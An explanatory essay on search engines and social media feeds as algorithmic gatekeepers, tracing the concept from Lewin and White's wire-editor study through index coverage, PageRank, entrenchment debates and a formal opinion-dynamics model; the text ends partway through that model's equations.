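# Search Engines and Social Media as Algorithmic Gatekeepers

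## What a gatekeeper is, and how search engines and feeds select

In communication studies, a gatekeeper is a person or organisation that controls which information passes from a large supply to an audience. For most of the twentieth century, the standard example was the newspaper editor, who received far more news than the paper could print. Search engines such as Google and social media platforms such as Facebook now have a similar role. A person has time for only a few of the billions of pages and posts that exist, and ranking software largely determines which ones they see. Since about 2000, philosophers, sociologists, economists and communication scholars have described these companies as gatekeepers and have argued over what the description implies. The idea dates from the 1940s, when it was first applied to groceries.

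### Lewin's channels and gates

The psychologist Kurt Lewin wanted to know why people eat what they eat. Lewin observed that families eat most of the food that reaches the table, so the question is how it gets there. Food travels through channels, such as buying, gardening and canning, and each channel has several sections. Somebody has to buy the meat, store it and cook it, and Lewin used the word "gatekeeper" for whoever controls the passage from one section to the next. Lewin's *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951) illustrates this general theory with interviews that researchers at the State University of Iowa conducted in 1942 with housewives in a midwestern town of about 60,000 people. The gatekeeper was nearly always the wife, although she chose with the tastes of her husband and children in mind.

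Lewin noticed that the forces acting on an item change once it passes through a gate. A high price discourages a housewife from buying a piece of meat, but after she buys it, the price makes her take care that nobody wastes it. Lewin thought the same pattern held for other channels, such as the one a news item travels through in a group.

Lewin also allowed for gates governed by "impartial rules" rather than gatekeepers. He wrote that an individual or group has the power to decide between "in" and "out" only when gatekeepers govern the gate. Anyone who wants a different outcome must then influence or replace the gatekeeper. Lewin did little to develop the idea of gates governed by rules, and his remark leaves open who writes them.

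### One wire editor, and then sixteen

David Manning White, a journalism researcher who had known Lewin at Iowa, applied the idea to news selection. A news story passes through many gates before it reaches a reader, from the reporter through the bureau chief to the editors at a press association (a news agency that sells its reports to newspapers). For *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted in 1964), White studied the last gate, the wire editor of a morning newspaper with a circulation of about 30,000, who chose national and international stories from those sent by three agencies. For one week in February 1949, the editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", kept every dispatch he rejected. At one each morning, after the pages were made up, he went through the rejected dispatches and wrote his reason on each, if he could remember one.

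About 12,000 column inches of copy came in that week and 1,297 went into the paper, so Mr. Gates rejected about nine-tenths. White sorted the reasons for rejection into two groups. In 423 cases Mr. Gates judged the event or the report not worth printing. Most of these notes were mild ("not interesting", "dull writing"), but he wrote "B.S." in 18 cases, "propaganda" in 16 and "He's too Red" in one. In the other 910 cases he was choosing among acceptable reports, and 640 of those notes were about lack of space.

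White concluded that news selection is "highly subjective" and rests on the gatekeeper's own experiences and attitudes. The tally supports this only in part, because lack of space accounts for nearly half of all the reasons. Space mattered more as the evening went on, and a story with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might not earn a place at eleven. But Mr. Gates could also write "no space" on a story he disliked. All three agencies sent a story in which an American cardinal criticised press coverage of the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary. Mr. Gates rejected it three times, once with the note "No space—pure propaganda", and later admitted to White a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". His notes, which he wrote himself after midnight, are therefore imperfect evidence of why he rejected stories.

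A more damaging criticism is that Mr. Gates had less to decide than White supposed. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, point out that he mainly chose between similar agency stories, and that later researchers found he largely reproduced the agencies' own mix of subjects. White's figures show this pattern for several categories. Labour news made up 5.5 per cent of both the copy received and the copy used, while national politics made up 14.5 per cent of the copy received and 15.8 per cent of the copy used. The large exception was human interest, which fell from 35 per cent to 23 per cent.

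Walter Gieber repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Across the Desk* (1956), which studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin afternoon dailies that took only the Associated Press. He interviewed the editors, watched them work, had them save a day's rejected copy and measured what share of the wire reached print. On average the papers used 51 per cent of the items, and what they used was close to a fair sample of what the agency had sent. In ten of the newsrooms the printing department controlled the flow of copy, and the editor's main worry was keeping it supplied. A political policy led one editor to reject stories about Democrats, and six others gave Republican news better display. But most of the opinions the editors voiced had no effect on what they chose. Gieber concluded that the press association was "the real selector" and that the editor was passive. "The automaton has not yet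 taken over the wire desk," he wrote, though selection already seemed mechanical to him.

The two studies differ partly because their editors worked under different conditions. Mr. Gates could choose from three agencies and had room for a tenth of their output, which left more scope for personal taste than Gieber's editors had with one agency and room for half. Still, later research mostly followed Gieber. Warren Breed had already described in 1955 how newspapers teach reporters to follow the paper's policy, and Edward Jay Epstein concluded in 1973 that in American network television news the organisation's values consistently overrode those of individual journalists. Gatekeeping theorists now use the word "routines" for practices that many news organisations share, such as deadlines and regular beats, and they identify these with Lewin's impartial rules. On this view, journalists were selecting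 much of the news by following rules well before ranking algorithms existed.

### From selection to information control

An editor can also let a story in and change it. White did this himself in the summer of 1947, when he worked on the copy desk of the *Peoria Journal* and trimmed the syndicated columns of the conservative writer Westbrook Pegler until the managing editor noticed that they were getting shorter. He told Reese and Ballinger decades later that his liberal politics had undoubtedly affected the cutting. A count of accepted and rejected stories would not have shown these cuts. In 1972 the sociologists George Donohue, Phillip Tichenor and Clarice Olien proposed a definition of gatekeeping that covers such changes. It includes the shaping, display, timing, withholding and repetition of messages as well as their selection, and Wallace (2017) adopts this list in *Modelling Contemporary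 Gatekeeping*.

In 2008, the information scientist Karine Barzilai-Nahon (later Nahon) extended the idea with a theory of "network gatekeeping", which treats every form of information control as gatekeeping and focuses on who holds power over whom. *Fuzziness of Inclusion/Exclusion in Networks* (Nahon, 2011) defines the theory's five terms. A *gate* is a point through which information passes, and *gatekeeping* is the process of controlling information there. The *gatekeeper* is the person, group or institution that controls the information and has discretion over how far to do so. The *gated* are those subject to the control, and a *mechanism* is a means of exercising it. In web search, Google is the gatekeeper, its ranking algorithm is a mechanism, and the gated include both the people who search and the owners of sites who want them to appear in the results.

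Wallace, by contrast, counts algorithms themselves as one of four types of gatekeeper, alongside journalists, individual amateurs and strategic professionals, provided that they select and shape information and make it available to an audience. Nahon's distinction between gatekeeper and mechanism seems better, because a ranking algorithm has no discretion over how far it is applied.

The real novelty is the attention to the gated, whom earlier writers had usually treated as powerless. According to Nahon, four attributes determine how much weight a gatekeeper gives to the claims of a particular gated party:

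- its political power in relation to the gatekeeper
- its ability to produce information
- its relationship with the gatekeeper (how direct, reciprocal and lasting it is)
- the alternatives open to it

A party can have or lack each of the four attributes, so there are sixteen possible combinations. A national newspaper might have all four in its dealings with Google, because it can lobby, it publishes things people search for, it may have regular contacts at the company, and many readers come straight to its site. The owner of a small site about local birds can produce information but may have none of the other three attributes. An ordinary searcher has little political power but can switch to another search engine in seconds, so being gated is sometimes a choice.

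A gatekeeper can also be subject to another gatekeeper. Google is a gatekeeper for its users, but German law led it to leave neo-Nazi sites out of its local results. In that case, the state was the gatekeeper and Google was among the gated.

### The parts of a search engine

A search engine answers queries from a collection of documents that it assembled beforehand. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into four parts. The *crawler* is a program that finds documents on the web and adds them to the collection. The *index* is a searchable record of the collection, which lets the engine find every document containing a given word without rereading them all. The *ranker* orders the documents by their likely relevance to the query. The *interface* is where the user types the query and sees the results, usually ten to a page by default.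 It may now show a generated answer, written by a language model, above the links or in place of them.

A page can fail to reach searchers at any of these points. If the crawler never finds it or the index does not hold it, it cannot appear in the results. If the ranker places it four-hundredth, it is still available, but almost nobody will get that far. A story at White's wire desk was either printed or rejected, whereas ranking raises or lowers a page's visibility, the chance that someone sees it, by degrees.

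The ranker first scores documents by the words they contain. If someone searches for "measles vaccine risks", a document that uses those words often gets a higher score because it is more likely to be about the subject. Words that occur in few documents count for more because they narrow the results further, so "measles" counts for far more than "risks". Modern rankers also use other evidence, such as the standing of the author or institution and the age of the page. Google's PageRank method treats links from other pages as signs of a document's importance. Machine learning supplies further signals, and the ranker combines everything into one ordering.

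People shape search rankings in advance, and in principle no editor needs to touch an individual result. Search companies employ assessors to read the documents returned for test queries and judge how relevant each one is. The assessors follow written guidelines, which at Google are 168 pages long. Engineers use these judgements to tune the ranker. They also have to choose a measure of success, and any choice involves assumptions. One common measure counts the relevant documents among the first ten results, so engineers who use it are in effect designing for a searcher who never looks past the first page. Coghlan and colleagues note that the criteria people use to judge results therefore build certain biases into the engine by design. Every page goes through the same procedure, so in one sense these are Lewin's impartial rules, but the procedure reflects somebody's idea of a good result and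 applies it to queries no assessor has seen.

### The steps of a feed

When a person opens a social media app, the software has to choose what to show in the feed without a search query to go on. It usually does this in three steps.

The software first gathers candidates, which are recent posts from the accounts and groups the person follows, along with posts by strangers that resemble things the person has responded to before. It drops posts that the person has already seen or that break the platform's rules.

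The software then scores each post by estimating the chance that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching, and combining the estimates from these statistical models into a single number. This is usually called engagement ranking. The company decides how much each reaction counts. If a reply counts much more than a like, posts that start conversations or quarrels will rank higher.

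Finally, the software sorts the posts by score, highest first. It typically also adjusts the feed, for instance to break up a run of posts from one account or to insert advertisements. Whatever the user then does with the feed becomes data for the next round of scoring.

This design makes feeds differ from search in two ways. The score depends on the user's own history, so feeds are personalised (different users get different posts) from the start. And because no query fixes the subject, posts on unrelated subjects compete for the same place, such as a cousin's wedding photographs and a report from a war. Mr. Gates made the same kind of comparison every night between human interest and foreign politics, but he made one selection for 30,000 households, while a feed makes a separate one for each user.

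### "De facto algorithmic gatekeepers"

*Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, by the economists Fabrizio Germano and Francesco Sobbrio (2018), applies the older theory of gatekeeping to companies that use ranking algorithms. It presents a mathematical model of how rankings affect what people read and learn. In the introduction, Germano and Sobbrio argue that ranking algorithms do so much to determine what counts as relevant that the search engines and platforms using them "necessarily" become gatekeepers, and they call these companies "*de facto* 'algorithmic gatekeepers'". In support, they cite Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum (2000), Bernhard Rieder (2005) and Laura Granka (2010) on search engines, as well as Philip Napoli (2015) and Zeynep Tufekci (2015), by which time the discussion had spread to social media.

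Algorithmic gatekeepers differ from news media in how they select. Germano and Sobbrio write that news media choose what to disclose at their discretion, case by case, while a search engine uses an automated procedure. The contrast looks less sharp after Gieber's study of sixteen editors than Germano and Sobbrio suggest, but even a rushed wire editor at least glanced at the copy, while nobody at a search company reads each item before it goes out.

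Google is a de facto gatekeeper, meaning that it is one in practice rather than by law or appointment. Unlike Mr. Gates, whom a newspaper hired as a gatekeeper, Google was not hired to choose which pages about vaccines the public reads. It offered to help people find things, and so many accepted that its ranking came to matter for what the public knows. By the time of the 2018 paper, Google was receiving over 3.5 billion queries a day, and by some estimates 80 per cent of all searches were attempts to find information rather than to reach a particular site or buy something.

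Nahon, who gives the fullest account of how gatekeepers arise in networks, argues that users "crown" them through the mass of their ordinary activity. Facebook opened in 2004 and by 2010 had more than 500 million active users, over half of whom logged in every day. This activity made Facebook a gatekeeper, and the company could then use its position to change the terms for its users. In 2005 it showed users' personal information only to their friends and their friends' networks. A few years later, most features showed it to everyone by default.

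If this is right, the word "necessarily" in Germano and Sobbrio's sentence is too strong, because ranking software alone doesn't make a company a gatekeeper. A new search engine with an excellent ranker but no users controls nobody's access. A company is more or less of a gatekeeper depending on how many people rely on its ranking and how easily they could go elsewhere, and it can lose the role.

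## Being left out of the index, and the first political argument about search

*Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted in 2007), by the information systems scholar Lucas Introna and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, was the first influential paper to argue that search engines posed a political problem and to doubt that competition would solve it. In 2000, about a dozen large search engines were competing for users, who could switch between them in seconds for free. If a gatekeeper's power depends on how easily people can leave, these companies had little of it. Later writers on search have mostly built on the paper's argument or disputed it.

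### Why exclusion might be political

The argument starts from the factual claim that search engines systematically leave out certain sites and types of site and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. The word "systematically" matters because if an engine missed pages at random, every site owner would run the same risk and the index would still be a fair sample of the web. Accidental exclusion can also be systematic. A crawler finds new pages by following links from pages it already has, so it tends to reach sites that many others link to and miss sites that nobody links to, even though no one at the company has anything against them. Excite, one of the larger engines of the period, excluded pages by design. Its director of search products said in 1999 that it purposely ignored a large part of the web for consumer-oriented rather than technological reasons,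 according to Dahn (2000), in *Counting Angels on a Pinhead*.

Introna and Nissenbaum regard the web as a political good, so they treat being left out of a search index as more than a commercial grievance. The web carries information that citizens need and, like a traditional public square, gives them a place to deliberate about politics. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that there are ethical limits to what markets should distribute. A public space is valuable partly because all sorts of people can speak and be heard in it. A search engine that keeps sending people to the same kinds of site therefore narrows what the web does for a society, even if each searcher is satisfied.

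Introna and Nissenbaum doubt that competition will make engines fix this, because searchers know too little to leave an engine that omits useful pages for one that includes them. Searchers can judge only the results an engine returns, so someone who gets ten decent results has no reason to suspect that a better page is missing from the index. The companies also keep their algorithms secret, and few users would understand them anyway.

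Search companies also need large audiences, so they have little reason to index a site with forty devoted readers. In 1999 the computer scientist C. Lee Giles told the technology reporter Rachel Chalmers that these companies want as many visitors as possible and therefore index the most popular information, leaving the rest to specialised services.

Anderson's argument would apply even in a perfect market, where searchers knew everything about every engine and switched freely. The engines would then supply what people want when they search, which might be mostly shopping and celebrity news. But people also have interests as citizens, such as being able to find a minority's side of a dispute, and they do not express those interests by choosing a search engine.

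These reasons are not equally strong. Searchers are only partly ignorant of what an index leaves out, since anyone looking for a page they already knew about would notice that it was missing, and in 1999 anyone could run the same query on two engines and compare. The point does hold for pages that nobody knows to look for, as is the case for most unknown authors' pages. The argument from citizenship is harder to refute, but it is easier to reject for someone who thinks of a search engine as a private convenience, like a restaurant guide. That person can accept all the facts about exclusion and see nothing political in them.

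Ralph Schroeder, a scholar of the internet, disputes the diagnosis on other grounds. In *Does Google shape what we know?* he argues that search engines only channel people's attention, while other media supply the content. He describes an automaton that rules, but whose output users determine. This argument is more convincing for ranking than for indexing, because users' clicks and links can influence the order of the pages an engine has stored, but users can't click on results for pages it hasn't stored.

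Introna and Nissenbaum proposed disclosing the rules for indexing and ranking, introducing some form of public oversight, and designing fairer search tools.

### The sixteen per cent

The best evidence available to Introna and Nissenbaum came from Giles and his colleague Steve Lawrence at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. In *Accessibility of Information on the Web*, published in *Nature* in July 1999, Lawrence and Giles estimated that no search engine covered more than about 16 per cent of the web. Nobody had a list of all web pages to check an index against, so they first had to estimate how many there were.

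Chalmers described the method that week. Every computer on the internet has a numerical address, and the system then in use allowed about 4.3 billion of them. Lawrence and Giles tried addresses at random to see whether a web server answered, and from the proportion that did, they calculated that there were 16 million servers. Excluding printers, routers, machines behind firewalls and others with nothing for the public to read left 2.8 million. They then picked 2,500 servers at random and found an average of 289 pages on each, which gives a total of about 800 million pages. They worked out each engine's share of this total from the engines' own page counts and a comparison based on 1,050 test queries.

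Northern Light had the largest index, with 128 million pages, or 16 per cent, just ahead of AltaVista and Snap with 15.5 per cent each. Google, then less than a year old, had 7.8 per cent, and Lycos had 2.5. The indexes overlapped so little that together all eleven engines covered 42 per cent, more than double the share of the largest alone. New pages could take months to appear on any of them.

Newspapers repeated the 16 per cent figure widely and often wrongly. Dahn, who managed library services at a law firm, complained that they had changed "publicly indexable" to "publicly accessible". The 800 million pages excluded those that engines did not normally consider, such as pages behind search forms or free registration, pages whose owners had told crawlers to keep out, and most PDF documents. The engines' share of what the public could read was therefore lower than reported. Dahn also noticed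 that 9.8 per cent of Northern Light's index consisted of dead links. Excluding these lowered its share from 16 per cent to 14.4.

Other problems make the figure less certain without clearly raising or lowering it. A few sites had enormous numbers of pages, and a sample of 2,500 servers could easily miss them all, so Lawrence and Giles warned that the web might be larger than they estimated. The indexes were also growing fast. By the time the article appeared, Fast Search had around 200 million pages, a quarter of the February estimate of the web's size, though the web had grown since then too.

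Introna and Nissenbaum needed evidence about which pages were missing, because even an exact figure for how many would not have proved their political claim. The missing 84 per cent could have been a random sample of the web, or mostly rubbish, and then its absence would have favoured nobody. Lawrence and Giles supplied some of this evidence, since they also reported that engines did not treat all sites equally. *Search engine bias*, Van Couvering's later doctoral thesis on the industry, describes results that favour large and commercial websites, as well as sites from certain countries and in certain languages.

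### How a page gets left out

Google divides search into three stages, crawling, indexing and serving results, and tells site owners that it guarantees none of them, even for a page that follows all its guidelines. The causes of exclusion differ by stage.

The web has no central register, so Google finds a page through a link from one it already knows or through a sitemap, a list of pages that the site's owner submits. It may never find a page that has neither. Once Google knows about a site, an algorithm determines how often to visit it and how many pages to fetch. Signals of quality and popularity help set the frequency, according to court documents from the American antitrust case against Google, collected by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2025). The publication cautions that the statements came from people outside Google and may not describe current practice. If they are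 accurate, popular sites have an advantage before Google ranks any pages.

The owner may have blocked the page, deliberately or by mistake. Owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from parts of a site, a "noindex" tag to ask search engines not to list a page, or a login to keep crawlers out. Blocking a page in robots.txt also keeps the crawler from reading a noindex tag on it, so Google may still list the page, with almost no description, if other sites link to it.

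Site owners can treat search engines differently, which matters for the market argument. Crawling uses a site's computing resources, but a large engine sends visitors in return. *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, which argues that large engines have a built-in advantage, cites court testimony by Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft that owners give large engines more freedom to crawl and often block small ones. A new competitor might therefore be unable to build a full index, no matter how good its software was. Introna and Nissenbaum worried that searchers would not know to switch engines, but in this case even well-informed searchers would have no better engine to switch to.

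Google may also find a page and decide not to store it. Google's *Page indexing report*, which shows site owners which of their pages are in the index, has two labels for this. "Discovered - currently not indexed" usually means that Google put off visiting the page to avoid overloading the site. "Crawled - currently not indexed" means that Google fetched the page but left it out, and the explanation of the label gives no reason. Elsewhere Google names low quality as a common cause. Another is duplication, because Google groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. It can overrule an owner who has marked a different page as the original.

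Law or company policy can lead Google to remove a page it has already stored from its results. In 2014, the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name still brought up a newspaper's 1998 notices about an auction to recover his debts. The court held that a search engine may have to drop such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online. People can still find the page by searching for other words in the notice. By contrast, Google removed the neo-Nazi sites from its German results for all searches.

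Finally, a page can be in the index and still not appear in the results. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, explained why in testimony recorded in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). When a query arrives, the engine goes down the index's list of pages for each word and picks out those that appear on every list. A simple query can match ten million pages, and the lists are too long to read to the end. Google therefore sorts each list beforehand so that pages likely to be good come early, and stops reading when it has tens of thousands of matches. It then ranks these, with a first round of scoring that keeps several hundred for a further phase that uses machine learning.

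A page can be in the index and contain every word of a query, yet never receive a score for that query. Engineers would call this a retrieval limit rather than exclusion or demotion, but for that query it has the same effect as leaving the page out of the index.

### Does the difference matter to the owner?

For a broad query, ranking very low differs little from being left out of the index. A site about local birds that ranks four-hundredth for "garden birds" gets practically no more visitors from that search than it would if it were not indexed.

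The difference is clear when the query is narrow. If someone types the name of the village and a rare warbler, only three stored pages may match, and the bird site will be among them if Google has indexed it. If Google has not, no query will bring it up. Being indexed therefore gives a page a chance of reaching people who already know roughly what they want, such as a journalist checking a name or a reader looking for an article they have seen before. That has real value, but it is less than Introna and Nissenbaum hoped for, since a forum for political deliberation should also bring people things they did not know to ask for.

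Owners can also do more about exclusion than about a low position. Google tells them which pages it has not indexed, usually gives a reason, and lets them ask it to crawl a page again after they fix a fault. It also warns that an indexed page will not appear in every search or always at the same rank. A page may drop from fifth place to fiftieth because its owner broke a rule, other pages were better, or the algorithm changed, and the owner cannot tell which from the indexing report.

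Ranking a page low and leaving it out of the index need different justifications. Some pages have to rank low because only one can be first. Places in the index are much less scarce, so an owner can reasonably ask why a page was left out. Still, the owner of the bird site would probably give up a guaranteed place in the index for a place on the first page of results for one popular query, and would be right to if the aim were to attract visitors.

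### After the indexes grew

The worry about coverage is weaker now in one respect, because Google's index is far larger. Its 7.8 per cent coverage in 1999 amounted to about 62 million pages. At the 2023 trial before the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a government lawyer suggested to Nayak that the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020, more than six thousand times as many. Nayak replied that he did not know the specific number, "but maybe". Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages.

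This growth counts against Introna and Nissenbaum's doubts about the market. No regulator ordered it, and engines competed openly for years over the size of their indexes. Competition corrected the shortage of coverage that Lawrence and Giles had measured, at least for ordinary pages that crawlers can reach.

It did not end exclusion, though, and it made exclusion harder to measure. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knows Of 130 Trillion Pages On The Web* (2016) reported that Google knew of 130 trillion pages and had not indexed all of them. An index of 400 billion pages would cover far less than one per cent of that total, but the comparison means little, because an online shop can generate a separate address for every combination of colour, size and sorting order, all showing the same shoes. The number of addresses therefore has no natural limit, and most of the missing ones are no loss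 to anybody.

The more useful question is therefore how Google decides what to keep. Nayak said that the index had shrunk for a period, which concerned engineers who wanted it to be comprehensive, but he also said that bigger is "not necessarily better, because you might fill it with junk". Few people would want junk in the index, but somebody has to define it, and a definition that works well on average may be wrong about an amateur's badly formatted page on a subject that nobody else covers. The search engines of 1999 missed many pages because they could not keep up with the web. Google now also leaves out pages that it has already crawled, so more of the exclusion is deliberate.

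The number of alternatives has also fallen. In 1999 a searcher could make up for one engine's gaps by using ten others. Van Couvering traces how media corporations bought the early engines and how pay-per-click advertising then turned the industry into an "oligarchy" of a few companies. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, the judge who had heard Nayak's testimony, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He based the ruling largely on the contracts that made Google the default engine in browsers and on phones. Introna and Nissenbaum had predicted a different failure, but the ruling supports their conclusion that competition alone would not protect people who depend on search. A page that Google drops today loses far more of its audience than one that Northern Light dropped in 1999.

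Granka (2010) had already asked which early concerns about search engines were still relevant, and concluded that changes in the technology required a new way to measure diversity online. A percentage of the whole web is a poor measure of diversity. Researchers can learn more by taking a collection whose full contents are known and checking which parts of it a search engine returns.

### What Google returns from Reddit and Twitter

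Poudel, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, did this for two social media platforms. They had nearly everything visible on Reddit from January 2023, about 36 million posts and 254 million comments in 336,949 themed forums, called subreddits. They also had a nearly complete record of 24 hours on Twitter (now X) in September 2022, some 375 million tweets. They chose 1,000 keywords from the Reddit data, ranging from common to rare, and searched Google for each, restricting the results to one platform and the matching dates.

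The searches returned posts from 35,094 subreddits, about a tenth of the total, and 21,920 of roughly three million hashtags, less than one per cent. These proportions alone prove little, because a thousand keywords could never bring up everything. Comparing the order of prominence on the platform with the order in Google's results is more informative. Poudel and colleagues measured the gap with a score that rises from 0, when two rankings agree, towards 1 as they diverge. The score was 0.64 for subreddits and 0.73 for hashtags, compared with about 0.30 for random comparisons within the platform data. Busier communities were more likely to appear, but activity explained only about 42 per cent of the variation among subreddits and 21 per cent among hashtags.

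Pornography and cryptocurrency appeared in the search results less often than their share of the platforms would predict, and gaming appeared more often. Subreddits missing from the results also had more toxic language than those present, according to an automatic classifier, although the difference on Twitter was marginal. Much of this looks like filtering that many users would welcome.

Poudel and colleagues describe the missing material as "suppressed", but their method cannot establish that. They sampled results pages and could not inspect the index. A hashtag that never came up might be absent from the index, or it might be indexed but ranked too low to appear for any of the thousand queries. Private subreddits were rare in the results, as one would expect, because neither outsiders nor crawlers can read them. One of the most under-represented forums was r/AskReddit, a huge and mostly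 harmless forum for general questions, which Google probably has no reason to suppress. A ranker designed to vary its results will reduce the largest forum's share whatever that forum contains.

The results for politics come closest to Introna and Nissenbaum's concern. Political subreddits and hashtags were less likely to appear than their activity would suggest, and so was a hashtag for Mahsa Amini, whose death in Iran a few days earlier had set off protests. Poudel and colleagues suspect moderation policies are the cause, but they did not test other explanations, such as a delay in crawling tweets about such a recent story. Their Twitter data cover a single day, so they cannot show whether the hashtag became easier to find later that week.

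## Ranking by popularity, and who gains from it

Search engines rank pages partly by popularity. The best-known measure is PageRank, which Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published in 1998. After Google succeeded, most large engines adopted similar measures, and researchers began to argue over whether search makes popular sites even more popular.

### How PageRank works

PageRank does not count all links equally. A link from an important page counts for more than one from an obscure page, and a page with many links passes less through each. The formula is:

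PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages in the collection. The sum (Σ) runs over every page q that links to p. PR(q) is the score of q, and L(q) is the number of links on it. The damping factor, d, is between 0 and 1, usually 0.85.

The formula describes someone who surfs the web at random. With probability 0.85, the surfer follows one of the links on the current page, each equally likely. Otherwise, the surfer jumps to a random page in the whole collection. PR(p) is the probability that the surfer is on page p at any given moment, so the scores of all pages add up to 1. Because each score depends on other scores, a computer starts by giving every page the same score, then reapplies the formula until the scores barely change.

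Suppose the web has three pages. A and B link to C, and C links to A. Nothing links to B, so B gets only the first term, 0.15/3 = 0.05. C gets 0.05 plus 0.85 times the combined scores of A and B, and A gets 0.05 plus 0.85 times the score of C. The solution is about 0.46 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.49 for C.

A has only one more incoming link than B but scores nine times as high. Its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, and C links to nothing else, so A receives all the score that C passes on. If C added a link to B, A and B would each score about 0.26. A would lose almost half its score even though nobody had changed A or removed a link to it.

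PageRank does not depend on the query, so a search engine has to combine it with evidence about the page's content. The computer scientists Cho and Roy (2004) wrote in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* that Google already used more than 100 factors, though they still regarded PageRank as the core. PageRank is now one signal among many. The dispute about it also applies to other popularity-based rankings, such as those that use clicks.

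### The charge of entrenchment

People can link only to pages they know about, and they learn about many pages from search engines. If an engine puts well-linked pages first, more people find those pages and some link to them, which keeps the pages at the top. A new page has few links, so few people find it and few can link to it, however good it is. Pandey, Roy and colleagues point out in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* that popularity is an especially poor guide to the quality of new pages, because hardly anyone has had a chance to judge them. They propose making the ranking partly random.

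Large sites have a further advantage. When a national broadcaster publishes a page, it can link to that page from its well-linked home page and pass on some of the home page's score. An amateur's page on the same subject gets no such help.

The political scientist Matthew Hindman called the outcome "Googlearchy", meaning rule by the most heavily linked. For *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), his team took 12 lists of 200 political sites from search engines and crawled the links three steps out from each site, collecting about 3 million pages. Links to the political sites followed a power law, a distribution in which a few sites have an enormous number of links and most have almost none. Traffic was similarly unequal. Hindman found that a small group of sites dominated each political topic, and concluded that it was misleading to say the internet democratises politics. Although the data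 establish that links and traffic were concentrated, we cannot tell from them how much of this search engines caused.

Cho and Roy tried to isolate that cause. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20 per cent of pages that started with the most links received more than 70 per cent of the new links, while the bottom 60 per cent received almost none. But this could happen without search engines, because people who only follow links also arrive mostly at well-linked pages. Cho and Roy therefore compared two imaginary webs.

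Cho and Roy compared two models of how people find web pages. In the first, people find pages only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, defined as the share of users who like it. In the second, people find pages only through a single search engine, which always lists the same pages in order of popularity. From AltaVista's click records and a large crawl of the web, Cho and Roy estimated that visits in the second model would be proportional to popularity raised to the power 9/4. A page that 90 per cent of users like would then get 140 times the visits of a page that 10 per cent like, compared with nine times in the first model.

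They applied this to a new page that every visitor would like but only one user in 100 million knows about at first. The page takes about 25 units of time to become universally popular if users find it by following links, and 1,650, or 66 times as long, if they find it through search.

That figure, which later writers often repeated, depends heavily on how many users know the page at first. If one in ten million does, the same formulas give a less than fivefold delay. If one in a million does, the page becomes popular sooner through search than through links, because a page's popularity rises almost immediately once it reaches a reasonable rank. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about pages that start with almost no audience, such as those of unknown authors, than about new pages in general.

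### The reply from varied queries

Cho and Roy's imaginary search engine gives everyone the same list, while real engines give different lists for different queries. In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) argued that this difference reverses Cho and Roy's conclusion. They collected data on 28,164 websites, 26,124 from Yahoo's random page service and the rest from a list of the busiest sites. They got the number of links to each site's main page from Yahoo and three months of traffic data from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar.

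If people only followed links at random, a site with ten times as many links as another should get ten times the traffic. If they only used search, and engines ranked all pages in one fixed order, Fortunato and colleagues estimate that it should get about 63 times the traffic. In the data, it got about six times as much, less than in either scenario, over the range where a simple curve fitted.

Fortunato and colleagues explain this by noting that many queries are narrow. A page about the warblers of one village may rank millions of places below a broadcaster's home page across the whole web. But a search for those warblers does not return the broadcaster's page, and the village page may come first. To test the idea, they simulated 4.5 million queries, with the lengths of the result lists matched to those of 200,000 real AltaVista queries and each list ordered by PageRank alone. The simulated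 relation between links and traffic closely followed the measured one.

This is good evidence against the most extreme prediction, that a few sites end up with all the traffic. It is weaker evidence that search makes the web more equal, as the preprint, *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, claimed. The comparison is with an imaginary surfer who clicks at random, which real people without search engines would not do. The traffic figures also include visits through bookmarks and emailed links, and toolbar users may not have been typical. Fortunato and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people see less need to link to sites that search engines already make easy to find.

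The reply also does not refute Hindman's main finding. Varied queries spread visitors across subjects, but everyone who asks the same question about vaccines or abortion may still see much the same list. Germano and Sobbrio argue in a footnote to their 2018 paper that already popular sites can gain more traffic within a topic even if overall traffic is less concentrated. Their model covers a single query of this kind.

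### Germano and Sobbrio's model

The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether to vaccinate a child. One answer is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one beforehand. A fixed number of websites each report one answer and never change it. Each site is right with probability q, which is greater than one half.

Readers arrive one after another, and each makes one search and clicks on one site. Each reader has a hunch about the right answer, which is correct with probability p, also greater than one half. The reader also has an impression of what most websites say, which is correct with probability μ. Germano and Sobbrio assume that μ × q is greater than p, so a reader who wanted only the truth would do better to follow the apparent majority of websites than the hunch.

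But readers also like to have their hunches confirmed, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much. A site is worth γ to a reader if it agrees only with the hunch, 1 − γ if it agrees only with the apparent majority, 1 if it agrees with both, and 0 if it agrees with neither. The model divides this value by the number of sites that report the same answer, because a reader does not want an answer more when more sites give it.

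The search engine gives each site a ranking score, and the scores add up to 1. Readers notice high-ranked sites more, so the model multiplies a site's value by its score:

chance of clicking on a site = (its score × its value) / (the sum of score × value over all sites)

After each reader, the engine updates every score:

new score = ν × old score + (1 − ν) × the chance that this reader clicked on the site

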